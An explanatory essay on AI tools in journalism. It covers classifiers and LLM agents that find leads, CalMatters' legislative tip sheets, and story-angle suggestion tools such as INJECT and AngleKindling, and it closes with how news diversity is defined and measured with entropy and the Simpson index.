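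The classifier had a recall of 92% in the team's own tests, so it probably missed some cases in the full collection too, and only a check of the discarded documents could show which. It also could not find cases missing from the collection. Norder (2017), in *Atlanta Journal-Constitution to share documents from 'Doctors & Sex Abuse' investigation*, acknowledged that some boards' websites lacked documents and that the copying programs may not have caught every order. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Doctors & Sex Abuse* (2016) adds that boards imposed secret penalties and worded public orders vaguely, which made the full scale of the abuse impossible to determine.

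Robbins found the lead while reading documents for another story. The classifier found thousands more cases of a kind he had already recognised, but it could not have identified the subject on its own.

### Agents that write a tip sheet

An LLM needs no labelled examples, so in principle a reporter can give it a dataset and ask what is interesting. In *Using Generative Agents to Create Tip Sheets for Investigative Data Reporting*, Veerbeek (2024) tested this with three agents, all running on the same version of GPT-4. An agent here is an LLM that has a role and can take several steps, such as writing code, running it and reacting to the result.

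The "reporter" agent examined the data and wrote ten questions. For each question, the "analyst" drafted a plan, the "editor" criticised it using guidelines on sound data journalism, and the analyst ran the revised analysis. The reporter then judged whether the result was newsworthy, needed more analysis or should be dropped. The editor asked for further checks on anything newsworthy, and the reporter then condensed the results into a ten-point tip sheet.

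Veerbeek used the data behind five published investigations, which covered a scoring system for homeless people in Los Angeles, headlines in Russian and Hungarian media, Spanish emergency contracts, killings in Bangladesh and political advertising in Taiwan. The baseline was GPT-4 answering each question from a single prompt, with no plan or feedback. Three runs of each setup on each dataset gave 300 tips, which the researchers rated without knowing which setup had produced them.

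| Share of tips that were | Baseline | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inferences from the data | 82% | 89% |
| Potentially newsworthy | 52% | 67% |
| Similar to a finding in the published story | 28% | 34% |

The paper concludes that typically only a third of the findings end up in the final article. This figure measures overlap with what human reporters had chosen to include in already published stories, not the share of tips that editors chose to print. A tip outside the overlap could still be good. Some of the stories were more than a year old, so they might have been in GPT-4's training data.

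The agents' advantage on this measure is about nine tips out of 150, which could easily be chance. Their advantage in newsworthiness is more convincing because it appeared in all five datasets, but the standard was generous. A tip passed if it fitted any one of eight news values, such as "bad news" or "magnitude".

The dataset of Spanish contracts contained errors that had little effect on totals but distorted the finer comparisons that the reporter and editor agents kept asking for. Validity fell from 100% for the baseline to 93%, and overlap with the story fell from 40% to 27%. The analyst sometimes noted that the data might be wrong, but the tip sheet didn't include the warning, so a journalist who read only its ten points would have had no reason to suspect the data.

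Today's models would surely write better code than the 2024 models Veerbeek tested, but the test removed much of the difficulty of finding a lead. Veerbeek gave the agents single-file datasets that were mostly ready to use and that prize-nominated reporters had already found worth investigating. The test also didn't count the important findings that the agents missed.

In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) later tested OpenAI models on a live stream of trade articles. The models extracted examples of newsrooms using AI and rated how newsworthy each one was from 1 to 5. The best model, o3, found the examples with an F1 score of 94%. The ratings were much less reliable. Depending on the model, they matched the average human rating exactly in 14% to 46% of cases and came within one point in 72% to 92%. Coming within one point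 is easy on a five-point scale, since a tool that always answered 3 would do so for everything rated 2, 3 or 4.

The three human raters agreed little with one another either. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the models' apparent error is therefore disagreement about what counts as news, which a better model can't remove.

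Hagar and colleagues then ran the system for a week. It extracted 274 examples from 89 articles, and a reporter on the beat rated a random 20 of them. Precision and recall for the most newsworthy items were both 50%. The system tended to overrate vague descriptions of new technology and underrate plain tools that had changed how a newsroom worked. But three of the 20 items were new to the reporter and rated highly by both the reporter and the system. A typical run cost about 15 cents, which is good value even at 50% precision for someone who would otherwise skim 89 trade articles.

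### What reporters wanted

Interviews help explain why a single newsworthiness score satisfies few people. In *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools*, Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos (2023) showed science journalists a prototype that covered computer science preprints, which are papers researchers post before peer review. The prototype gave each paper a newsworthiness score, a score for how well it suited a particular outlet, and some suggested angles. Journalists could sort and filter papers by these scores, and open a paper to check them.

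The journalists thought the tool could help them plan which leads to explore, find a wider range of sources and understand difficult research. Their needs depended on their audience, experience and format, and on whether they were freelance or on staff. A freelancer has to guess what an editor will buy, so the outlet score might matter more to her than general newsworthiness. In the interviews, the journalists also brought up competition between outlets and how attention clusters on a few subjects. The outlet score could easily add to that clustering because it relied on what each outlet had published before.

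Cifliku and Heuer (2025), in *This could save us months of work*, interviewed eight journalists in Germany about investigative work and showed them a video of a prototype for collecting web data. The journalists mostly wanted help with tedious work. One had to check about 18 websites regularly. Others said local regulations and council records were scattered across sites with no common format, and asked for a tool that could collect them in response to a plain-language request. Two said they seldom had large datasets and usually worked from small pieces of leaked information, which they compared with other sources.

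Seven of the eight could program, so the group was hardly typical, and they were reacting to a video rather than using a tool. But their requests suggest that collecting the records may be a bigger obstacle than ranking them. A reporter already investigating a particular company needs to know when its name turns up, rather than how a tool scores each record for newsworthiness.

### CalMatters and the California legislature

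Digital Democracy, a database run by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, is one of the largest working examples. It records every bill, vote and donation in California's state politics and every word spoken in public hearings. The project builds on earlier work at California Polytechnic State University, whose researchers also developed a prototype tip sheet. *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* (Howe, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) describes the events that triggered a tip, which included a close vote, a member breaking with their party and an argument between a lawmaker and a witness.

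CalMatters calls its current triggers "phenomena". Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter* gives the examples of a legislator speaking far longer than usual, a bill whose text changes drastically at the last minute, and a vote inconsistent with a member's record. LLMs go through the bills and transcripts, and registered reporters receive the results as Tip Sheets. Student employees check the transcripts and match statements to speakers, which matters because misidentifying a speaker would link the wrong lawmaker to a donor.

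The public can search the database but doesn't see the tips. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, Neil Chase, CalMatters' chief executive, compares the tips to a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." He told Newspack that people will choose among the tips for a long time, perhaps always, because the phenomena "don't take news value into account as much as we'd like".

The platform helped produce stories in 2025 on questionable local projects that received hundreds of millions of dollars, lawmakers who cut off public testimony, and a lawmaker who had misled the public for decades about his police service (CalMatters, 2026). The series was a finalist for a Toner Prize, a US award for political reporting. CalMatters has trained more than 60 outside reporters and extended the platform to Hawaii with the newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat. It reports a grant of $1.8 million a year for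 five years to take the platform to more states (CalMatters, 2026).

These results cover the whole platform, and CalMatters doesn't report how many stories began with a Tip Sheet and how many with a reporter's own search. It also doesn't give the number of tips per published story, which would allow a comparison with the CNN alerts.

At a training session described in National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026), the reporter Ryan Sabalow looked up a wildfire liability bill that had died in committee. The database immediately showed that committee members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. That is an excellent lead but not yet a finding, because the unions may have backed members who already agreed with them. Learning which came first requires people who know what happened behind the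 scenes, and Sabalow told the trainees that no tool will beat being in the room.

### Do the tools widen coverage?

Finnäs argued that automation brings out local stories that rarely get covered otherwise, and the argument is strong where nobody was reading the records. The Atlanta paper could not have covered all the states by hand. In the survey by Howe and colleagues, only 37% of 193 journalists felt they had the resources to cover their state legislature, so the alternative to a tip about a hearing is often no coverage at all. The gain is less clear when a reporter spends a week on a statistical anomaly instead of talking to people. None of these studies compared a newsroom's coverage before and after it adopted such a tool.

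The tools can also search only what somebody has recorded and digitised. CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, makes this point in a 2026 review of 44 studies, noting that investigative reporting often depends on hidden or withheld information. The medical boards' private penalties are an example. If newsrooms follow the software's leads, agencies that publish good data may get more scrutiny than agencies that publish none, although the latter probably need it more.

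Software that looks for anomalies is poor at spotting a wrong that has become normal. In California, lawmakers often kill bills by not voting. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* describes popular bills against fentanyl dealers that died in committee without a single "no" vote. An alert for members who vote against their party would not have flagged this, and a lawmaker who dodges votes doesn't stand out if most colleagues do it too. Reporters already had a question in mind when they analysed more than a million votes in the database and exposed the practice.

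The usual response is to let reporters change the criteria. Journalists in Howe and colleagues' survey valued alerts they could set for particular people, issues or legislative actions. Custom alerts also ease a problem Mälstam raised, that every newsroom gets the same lead at the same moment and can compete only on speed. They also add local context. Sabalow told Editor & Publisher that when he worked at a small paper in Northern California, he cared mainly about his two local lawmakers, and Tip Sheets can now alert a paper like that whenever its local lawmakers speak or vote.

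Adjustable criteria work well for reporters who know what they want to follow. They help less with subjects nobody in the newsroom has thought of. Small newsrooms also have the least time and money to customise tools, though a shared service like the one CalMatters offers free to participating newsrooms helps with the cost.

A tool cannot find a meeting that left no usable record, whatever its settings, so people have to create one. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* describes the Documenters programme, in which the Chicago organisation City Bureau pays residents to take notes at government meetings. Local news stories and an experimental chatbot draw on the notes. Residents can record details that the official minutes might well leave out, such as that the public benches were full and nobody was allowed to speak.

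## Suggesting story angles

If a council doesn't let the public speak at a packed meeting, a reporter has a lead but still has to choose an angle, such as the chair who ran the meeting, the rules on public comment, or the residents who didn't get to speak. Several tools now suggest angles, mostly for documents a reporter already has.

*AngleKindling* (Petridis, Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2023) treats an angle as a starting point that a reporter develops into a more specific story idea by adding context and information. The paper gives the example of a proposed law. One angle is that the law might treat some group of people unfairly. A story idea based on that angle is to find out how earlier laws affected the group and what the new one would add. The angle largely determines whom the reporter interviews and what she looks up.

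People often mix up angles with four related things. The examples below are based on a press release from New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announcing zoning changes meant to provide more affordable housing and improve energy efficiency.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The general subject | Housing in New York |
| Angle | The question or perspective the story takes | Can people on low incomes afford the new homes? |
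| Hypothesis | A claim that reporting could prove false | Most of the new homes will cost more than a median-income household can pay |
| Framing | The choice of facts, words and context in the telling | Presenting the plan as help for tenants, or as a gift to developers |
| Headline | The words at the top of the story | "Who can afford the mayor's new homes?" |

Unlike a hypothesis, an angle can't be wrong, only unproductive. If the new homes turn out to be cheap, the hypothesis in the table is wrong, but the reporter may still have a good story about affordability. This distinction is easy to miss in AI suggestions because many are worded as predictions. For example, "The plan could lead to gentrification" combines an angle with an untested hypothesis.

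The same press release produced at least four angles when Petridis and colleagues tested two tools on it:

| Angle | What a reporter could do next |
|---|---|
| Whether low- and middle-income New Yorkers can afford the homes | Compare the plan with earlier "affordable" homes in the Bronx that required above-median incomes |
| Whether the plan would increase traffic | Ask city-planning experts about the proposed train lines |
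| Whether the plan would lead to gentrification | Look for recent evidence from areas the city has already rezoned |
| Whether residents want more development | Find out why a New Jersey town rejected it, then ask New Yorkers if they agree |

An LLM wrote the first three. The fourth came from an old newspaper article, and the journalist had to work out how it applied to New York.

### INJECT and its archive of earlier stories

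INJECT searches published journalism for story ideas. Researchers at City, University of London and their partners developed it with EU funding. Most of the journalists who helped design it wanted to start from verified news rather than social media, even when the researchers argued that published stories might limit the journalists' thinking.

The tool works in a sidebar next to the text a reporter is writing. Maiden, Zachos and colleagues (2018), in *Making the News*, describe the process:

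1. The reporter highlights some text, and the software extracts nouns, verbs and names as search terms.
2. The reporter picks one of six types of angle: numbers, people, background causes, future consequences, data visualisations or political cartoons.
3. The software adds words with similar meanings, so a search for "migration" also covers "exodus".
4. It keeps the articles that fit the chosen type. For background causes, an article needs more than 500 words and enough terms like "cause", "impact" and "studies".
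5. The sidebar lists the articles, along with the people, places, events and organisations named in them.

When the reporter moves the cursor over one of those names, a general prompt called a "spark" appears. The software makes a spark by inserting the name into a randomly chosen template. One template is a prompt to explore an organisation's history and background, and another is a prompt to consider how the story looks to a person's opponents. Because the choice is random, a spark about an organisation's history can appear even if that history is irrelevant to the story.

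Five journalists tried this early version. The three in Norway often found new angles in under three minutes, but none reported using the sparks. They also said they wrote better with angles they had thought of themselves than with ones the tool recommended. An editor at a British newspaper found the sparks more useful, and the spark about opponents led her to add new material to an article.

In a larger trial, described in *Digital Creativity Support for Original Journalism*, 12 journalists at three regional Norwegian newspapers had access to INJECT for two months in 2018. Ten of them published 72 stories with its help. Seven judges with journalistic or local expertise each rated 20 of these stories and 20 that the journalists had written without the tool. On seven-point scales, the median rating for novelty was 3 with INJECT and 2 without it. The median for value to local people was 5 in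 both groups.

The gap in novelty was moderate. The published test statistic implies that a rating of an INJECT story would be higher than a rating of another story about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The tool may not explain the whole gap. *Using computational tools to support journalists' creativity* (Franks, Wells and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journalists found INJECT more useful for features and investigations than for daily news. The researchers chose the comparison stories in proportion to each journalist's use of the tool, but apparently did not match them by story type. A long feature on a cultural subject will probably seem newer to local readers than a short crime report, whatever tool the reporter used.

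### How AngleKindling writes its suggestions

With INJECT, the reporter has to apply an angle from an old story to a new one. AngleKindling uses an LLM to write angles about the document itself. Petridis and colleagues designed it over three months with four professional journalists, meeting them for an hour a week. They first tried politicians' social media posts, but these contained too little text. The journalists suggested press releases, which are longer and full of claims.

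The researchers gave the journalists 15 minutes with each of two press releases and watched them look for angles. One release announced a hub for building offshore wind farms. Two of the journalists noticed that the city had hired a petroleum company to build it. One asked how long the company had lobbied for the contract, and the other questioned whether such a company should lead the city's move to green energy. They got to these questions by slowly collecting concrete details from a text full of praise for the city government.

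AngleKindling produces four lists from a press release: main points, possible controversies, possible negative outcomes, and questions to investigate. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. GPT-3 could not process a whole press release at once, so the software split the text into sections and ran four prompts on each.

In the first version, the prompt asked only for controversies that might arise. GPT-3 mostly returned generic statements, often worded as facts, such as "The plan will fail." The researchers then added three examples to each prompt, each pairing a section of a press release with angles the four journalists had thought of. The results became more specific and cautious. One was "The plan could lead to more traffic and congestion in New York City." Because the examples came from four New York-area journalists, their habits influenced every list the tool produced.

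A reporter can click on an angle to see related passages in the press release. To find these, another language model converts the angle and every sentence of the press release into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

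The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. AngleKindling highlights the five sentences with the highest scores. It also uses keywords to collect about 300 New York Times articles, compares each headline and first paragraph with the angle, and shows the closest match as background.

A sentence similar to a suggested angle may not support it. One suggested controversy was that the zoning plan might not do enough for people struggling with housing costs. The highlighted passage was a quote claiming that the plan would improve housing in poorer neighbourhoods. The quote gives a reporter a specific claim to question, but it is not evidence for the angle. The linked article was better evidence, because it described an earlier zoning measure that had not improved conditions for low-income New Yorkers. Other links were poor. The software retrieved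 an article about the federal coronavirus task force for a suggestion about the city's new task force on gun violence.

### Why the suggestions are pessimistic

Two of the four lists contain only things that could go wrong. The journalists asked for this because a press release already presents the favourable side, and they were more interested in what its writers would prefer not to reveal. They also found it tiring to come up with objections to claim after claim.

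The reasoning works for documents written by someone with an interest in looking good, but less well for an inspection report or a scientific paper, where a list of possible disasters could make coverage more alarmist. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding positive angles, such as unexpected ways people might benefit. They also propose showing reporters which kinds of angle they tend to choose, so that those who always pick the gloomiest suggestion are aware of it.

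Pessimism is also a limited kind of scepticism. Listing negative outcomes mostly means accepting the plan as described and considering what harm it might do. The journalists who noticed the petroleum company were asking how the plan came about and who stood to gain, and those questions could matter even if the wind hub works perfectly.

### What the 2023 comparison measured

Petridis and colleagues tested AngleKindling with 12 other professional journalists from across the United States. Each had 15 minutes to find story ideas with one tool, using either the zoning press release or one about the gun violence task force, then did the same with the other tool and the other press release. The researchers varied the order of both. The journalists then rated statements about each tool from 1 to 7.

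| Statement | AngleKindling | INJECT |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was helpful for coming up with story ideas | 6.17 | 3.92 |
| Coming up with ideas was mentally taxing | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| I would pursue some of the angles | 6.33 | 4.5 |

All 12 journalists preferred AngleKindling to INJECT. The differences in helpfulness and mental demand were statistically significant. The difference in whether the journalists would pursue the angles was not (p = 0.058, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The tools may still differ in this respect, because the gap was large, the sample was tiny, and the journalists disagreed widely about INJECT's angles.

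One of the journalists interviewed liked the surprising suggestion that there might be "infighting among the various agencies involved" in the task force. She clicked through to the press release and saw that the task force would bring together several city departments. Another liked the suggestion that the task force might unfairly target communities of colour as an idea for a story months later, when she could collect data on arrests and police deployments. The suggested questions to investigate were more useful for a quick story on the day.

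Petridis and colleagues tested a partial copy of INJECT, with four of its six features, only New York Times articles, and no search function. They doubt that a fuller version would have changed the result, because the journalists wanted concrete ideas rather than articles. This is plausible, since the sparks scored only 3.08 for helpfulness. But INJECT was made for stories in progress, so a test on press releases suited AngleKindling better.

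Journalists may also have preferred AngleKindling partly because of its summary. They rated its list of main points, which the INJECT copy lacked, highest of its features at 6.17, ahead of the controversies at 5.92 and the negative outcomes at 5.75. Some journalists used the main points as a guide to the press release and then read the whole text, although three complained that the list left out statistics and practical details they wanted.

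The study did not measure whether the suggestions were accurate or original, and none of the journalists had to turn an angle into a published story. They used a tool in every round, so the results can't show whether AngleKindling is better than 15 minutes of brainstorming without one. The low score for mental demand is ambiguous too, since a tool could make brainstorming easier by helping reporters think or by letting them think less.

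### Brainstorming in local newsrooms

GPT-3 is several generations old, and its training data ended in 2021. Current models can read a long press release in full along with its supporting documents, so they probably give fewer empty suggestions than AngleKindling did. Reporters also no longer need a special tool, because they can ask any chatbot for angles.

For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany between June and August 2025. Eleven of them used AI to brainstorm or come up with topics. One called it a "sparring partner" for reviewing his work, and another used it to check whether the arguments in political commentary were complete. A third used AI only at the start of an investigation, to get some impressions before asking people.

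The journalists disagreed about what AI could do for their story angles. Some expected it to sharpen a writer's perspective or lead to new ways of telling a story, but two doubted that it could fully understand the local context. These are opinions, not test results. The tools that the researchers showed the journalists on video collected and analysed police reports and did not suggest angles.

### Do suggestions widen a reporter's choice?

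The argument for these tools has four premises:

1. Reporters are short of time, so they consider fewer angles than a document would support.
2. A tool suggests some angles that a reporter would have missed.
3. The reporter can quickly tell which suggestions are worth following.
4. Reading the suggestions doesn't stop the reporter from using her own ideas.

If all four are true, the reporter chooses from a larger set of angles. But readers may not get more varied news, because many reporters could be choosing from the same set.

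Reporters under time pressure don't always lack ideas. One of the Norwegian journalists told the INJECT researchers that for everyday news, "we always have too many stories already". Ideas ran short at magazine meetings, where staff had to propose original subjects. A list of angles is probably more useful to a feature writer than to a daily news reporter on deadline.

The evidence that tools suggest angles reporters would have missed is decent but anecdotal. For example, one journalist hadn't considered how a zoning plan would affect traffic until a tool suggested it, and then became interested in interviewing experts about it. Nobody counted how often this happened or asked the journalists to list their own angles first, which would have made a count possible.

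### Generic suggestions and costly ones

Journalists can usually spot an empty suggestion. One read that a zoning plan "does not do enough to address the housing crisis" and said the criticism could be "made by anyone about anything". Such suggestions did little harm in the 2023 test because people skipped them.

A plausible suggestion with no evidence behind it can take much longer to assess. The journalist who saw the warning about gentrification thought it could well happen, but she had no idea how likely it was, and checking would take a long time. "Why would I go down that route?" she asked. The background article the tool offered was from 2015, too old to help her judge the new plan. Reporters can quickly see whether an angle is interesting, but often not whether there is a story in it, so the premise that they can quickly pick out good suggestions is only half right.

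More context should help with both problems. Suppose the council publishes a cheerful press release about its school-cleaning contract. Given only this text, an LLM may suggest that the contract could be poor value, which is true of any contract. Given the minutes and last year's inspection reports as well, it could suggest a story about the council renewing the contract before the March inspection that the company has to pass. A reporter can quickly test whether an angle is generic by checking if it would still make sense with a different press release, as only the first of these would.

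Some of the missing context isn't in any document. Several journalists in the 2023 study said they wanted to get from the press release to an interview as fast as possible. One said the best ideas would come from "people who are smarter than me on the topic" and asked for local organisations, leaders and experts to call. The people the INJECT copy listed were often too famous to interview easily or not relevant enough to the local story, and that feature scored just 2.5. Franks and colleagues describe a later version of INJECT that lists journalists, scientists and experts who have written about a topic. That would help much more with a story about vaccines than with one about school cleaners.

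### Anchoring on the first list

A journalist in the 2023 study worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. He feared that time spent on the tool's suggestions might blind him to angles he would have found on his own.

The study didn't test his worry, but Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in a student newsroom in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*. For 14 weeks, five student journalists could use a GPT-4 tool to turn news articles into short, acted videos for TikTok. The tool suggested characters, a premise and a script. The students used it for 20 of their 26 videos, called it a creative springboard and typically rewrote about half of each script. Yet they often accepted poor suggestions, including meaningless phrases and overly positive language, as did two professional television journalists in a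 shorter study.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format. The participants knew journalism but were new to this kind of video, so they treated the AI as the expert. Consistent with this explanation, on two occasions students who had reported the original story themselves chose to work without the tool, and the students added more of their own ideas as the weeks went by. If the explanation is right, a reporter who has covered schools for ten years should be less prone than a trainee to anchoring on a list of education angles. But accepting a weak script is different from overlooking an angle, so the study is only indirect evidence.

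The obvious remedy is for a reporter to spend five minutes writing down her own angles before asking the tool for others that are not on her list. The suggestions can't influence what she has already written, but they can still lead her to abandon it.

But she shouldn't wait too long to ask. Two British journalists in the first INJECT trial initially opened the tool only after they had a structure and some text, and its wide range of articles disappointed them. When they later used it during their research, one of them brought new voices into an article, though the material was still vague and did not change the article's overall direction. So the best time to ask is probably after the reporter has made her own list but before she starts writing.

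Reporters who think of their own angles first also lose part of what made AngleKindling popular, since it let people recognise angles instead of inventing them. A reporter with 15 minutes may reasonably decide that she doesn't have time to both think of angles and use the tool.

### The same angles in every newsroom

Press releases go to many newsrooms at once, and reporters who ask similar chatbots for angles may get similar lists. MediaPost's *AI, The Common Denominator* reports on an experiment published in *Science Advances*, in which readers rated stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than those written without them.

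The participants wrote short fiction, not news. Reporters who cover the same press release have to use many of the same facts, so their stories would be fairly similar even without AI. Still, AI suggestions could give each reporter more choice while narrowing the overall range of angles. Suppose a press release supports 20 angles, and five reporters each think of four at random. The chance that all five miss a particular angle is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so together they should think of 20 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 13 different angles. If all five instead choose only from the same list of eight AI suggestions, each has eight angles to consider rather than four, but together they can cover at most eight.

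| How the reporters work | Angles each one considers | Different angles among all five |
|---|---|---|
| Without a tool | 4 | About 13 |
| With only the tool's list | 8 | 8 |
| With their own list first, then the tool's | About 10 | About 16 |

The reporters who rely on the tool alone each have twice as many angles to choose from as before, but as a group they have about five fewer. Those who start with their own lists have more angles both individually and as a group. The effect on variety therefore depends heavily on whether the tool's suggestions add to people's ideas or replace them.

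In real newsrooms, the loss from relying on a tool is smaller than in this example's table. Reporters with similar training and deadlines already think of similar angles, so the group without a tool would probably come up with fewer than 13. Chatbots also vary their answers, and reporters ask different questions. But the table counts the angles reporters consider, not the ones they choose, and the loss could be larger if five reporters in a hurry all pick the easiest angle on a shared list.

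Reporters can make their lists less alike by giving the tool different material, such as their own interviews or local records, or by changing the prompt. A journalist in the 2023 study who liked writing about finance wanted to steer the suggestions toward it, and Petridis and colleagues propose letting reporters supply their own past angles as examples. This would make reporters differ more from one another, but it could make each one's work more repetitive. Cifliku and Heuer recommend shared prompt libraries, partly because some older colleagues struggle to write good prompts. Shared prompts help beginners, but they may also make the lists across a newsroom more alike.

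### Choosing angles by reader data

Three of the 12 journalists in the 2023 study asked for a tool that picks the angles most likely to interest readers. Petridis and colleagues suggest training a classifier on click-through rates (the share of people shown a story who click on it). Some of the German local journalists also linked AI-suggested angles to readers' interests, and one mentioned using reading histories. Tagesspiegel's assistant already does something related by checking story ideas against a target reader.

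There is a good argument for using reading data to suggest story angles. Three of the German journalists saw a gap between what reporters find interesting and what readers want to read. A reporter who has followed council procedure for years may overestimate how many people care about it, and the data could correct that estimate.

But clicks are a poor measure of an angle. Readers decide whether to click mostly from the headline and picture, so a dull headline can make a good angle look like a failure. Like the system trained on the San Francisco Chronicle's past coverage, a classifier would also be a poor guide to subjects the newsroom has neglected. And an angle can matter a great deal to a few people. A story about dirty classrooms in one school may attract fewer clicks than one about a restaurant opening, even if it gets the classrooms cleaned.

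Editors can avoid some of these problems by choosing an angle before they consult the data, then using the data to decide on the headline, length and format. They can also publish some stories on subjects with no track record, to collect data they would otherwise never get. Neither step settles how much weight readers' interests should have. When it came to interpreting the world, one of the German journalists said, "I would not trust myself, and I would not trust the AI as well."

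## What news diversity means and how it is calculated

Whether shared AI suggestions make the news less diverse depends on how researchers define diversity, including what they count and across how many outlets. In *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020) reviewed 206 articles and found that only 54% of the empirical studies that mentioned diversity or pluralism defined it.

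### Five things to count

News diversity is the variety of topics, sources and viewpoints in news coverage. Researchers also study the variety of outlets and of the news readers see.

| Variety of | Question | Example from the school-cleaning story |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | What are the stories about? | Council spending, children's health, low pay |
| Sources | Whom do the stories quote? | Councillors, inspectors, cleaners, parents |
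| Viewpoints | What do those people want or believe? | Keep the company, replace it, hire council cleaners |
| Outlets | Who publishes the news, and who owns the publishers? | Two newspapers with one owner, and a radio station |
| Exposure | What do readers see? | One headline on a phone |

In *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (1999), the media scholar Philip Napoli drew an influential distinction between source, content and exposure diversity. His "source diversity" refers to outlets and owners, which is confusing because reporters use "source" for a person they quote. The first three rows of the table fall under content diversity. In *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (2011), he argues that exposure diversity now matters more than the other two, because people with a huge choice of outlets may use only a few that suit their tastes.

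Variety within one outlet also differs from variety across many. Suppose a town has four outlets, and one quotes only officials, one only businesses, one only experts and one only residents. In a second town, each of the four outlets quotes all four groups equally. Taken together, the outlets' coverage is equally varied in both towns, but someone who reads only one outlet hears from one group in the first town and all four in the second.

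Diversity is easy to confuse with balance, impartiality and accuracy. Balance concerns how much weight a story gives each side of a dispute, impartiality means not favouring a side, and accuracy means getting the facts right. A story can quote people with many different views and still favour one of them or contain factual errors. In *Seeing the whole picture*, Magin, Stark and colleagues (2023) scored six German news outlets separately on diversity and neutrality. The national newspaper FAZ had the most varied topics, but the regional Rheinische Post did best at keeping journalists' own opinions out of news articles.

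### How much diversity is enough?

The right amount of news diversity depends on what the news is supposed to do for its readers. During a flood, a local paper that devotes almost every story to the flood is doing its job, even though its topics become much less varied. Magin and colleagues warn that too many topics can distract people from the most important problems.

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) takes possible answers from democratic theory. It covers recommenders, software that chooses which stories to show each reader, but the theories apply to any outlet. In the liberal model, people may read what they like as long as they know enough to vote and hear about serious crises. News organisations shouldn't deliberately exclude an opinion, but they don't have to give every opinion equal space. In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part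 in politics, so the news should include all significant interests in society and explain issues in depth. The deliberative model is based on reasoned debate, in which everyone has an equal chance to take part and people meet views that challenge their own. In critical theories, which Helberger discusses only briefly, marginalised people should get extra attention.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) turned these models into targets that a program can check.

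| Model | Main aim | Target for viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Readers follow their own interests | None |
| Participatory | Citizens take part in politics | Reflective: common views get more space |
| Deliberative | People reason with one another | Equal: every view gets the same space |
| Critical | Marginalised people get a hearing | Inverse: rare views get more space |

Which target follows from each theory is debatable. Helberger contrasts the participatory model's equality and tolerance with "proportionality", yet the 2020 paper gives the participatory model the proportional target. The table lists no target for the liberal model, but Magin and colleagues derive one from it. They expect the news to give each major party twice as much space as each small one, so that coverage reflects differences in size but small parties are still heard. Two teams can therefore both cite liberal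 theory and measure different things.

The choice of measure can move an outlet from first to last in a ranking. Magin and colleagues analysed 1,663 items on German domestic politics from 2018. Of the six outlets, the news magazine Spiegel came closest to their rule for parties. It came last on a deliberative measure of how evenly outlets spread their attention among civil society groups such as unions and churches. The second result is less reliable because the sample included only 149 items from Spiegel, and few of the people quoted in them spoke for such groups. An outlet's rating often differed more between two measures based on the same theory than between measures based on different theories.

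*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises research on recommenders for relying on liberal and deliberative theory, which look for rational ways to resolve conflicts. It argues that researchers should also consider agonism, which regards lasting political conflict as a normal part of democracy. An agonist might want the news to sharpen disagreements, and an even spread of calm quotes wouldn't show whether the news had done this.

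### Entropy and the Simpson index

The simplest measures have no target and show only how evenly the coverage is spread. Suppose two outlets each publish 100 quotes. Outlet A takes 70 from officials and 10 each from businesses, experts and residents, while outlet B takes 25 from each group. If pᵢ is the share of quotes from group i, the two usual formulas are:

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

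Simpson index: D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For outlet A:

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

D = 1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48

The same calculations for outlet B give 2 bits and 0.75, the highest possible scores with four groups. Both measures are zero if all the quotes come from one group.

Entropy measures how uncertain you are about which group a randomly chosen quote came from. Finding out takes two yes-or-no questions for outlet B, while "Was it an official?" is usually enough for outlet A. The Simpson index is the chance that two quotes picked at random come from different groups, if the same quote can be picked twice. Some writers use the name for the sum of squares alone, where a high figure means low diversity, so it's worth checking which version a study reports.

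The two measures usually agree, and Magin and colleagues say researchers can treat entropy and an index based on squared shares as equivalent. But the measures don't always rank outlets the same way. Outlet C in the next table quotes 50 officials, 50 business people and nobody else.

| Outlet | Quotes per group | Entropy | Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.36 | 0.48 |
| B | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
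| C | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Outlet A is more diverse than C by entropy but slightly less diverse by the Simpson index. The Simpson index squares each group's share, which makes small shares tiny, so it mostly reflects the largest groups. Entropy is more sensitive to small groups. An editor who worries about leaving people out should probably prefer entropy, and one who worries about a single group dominating should prefer the Simpson index.

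### From quotes to owners and search results

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized groups that would produce the same score. The effective number is 4 for outlet B and about 1.9 for outlet A, even though A has four groups.

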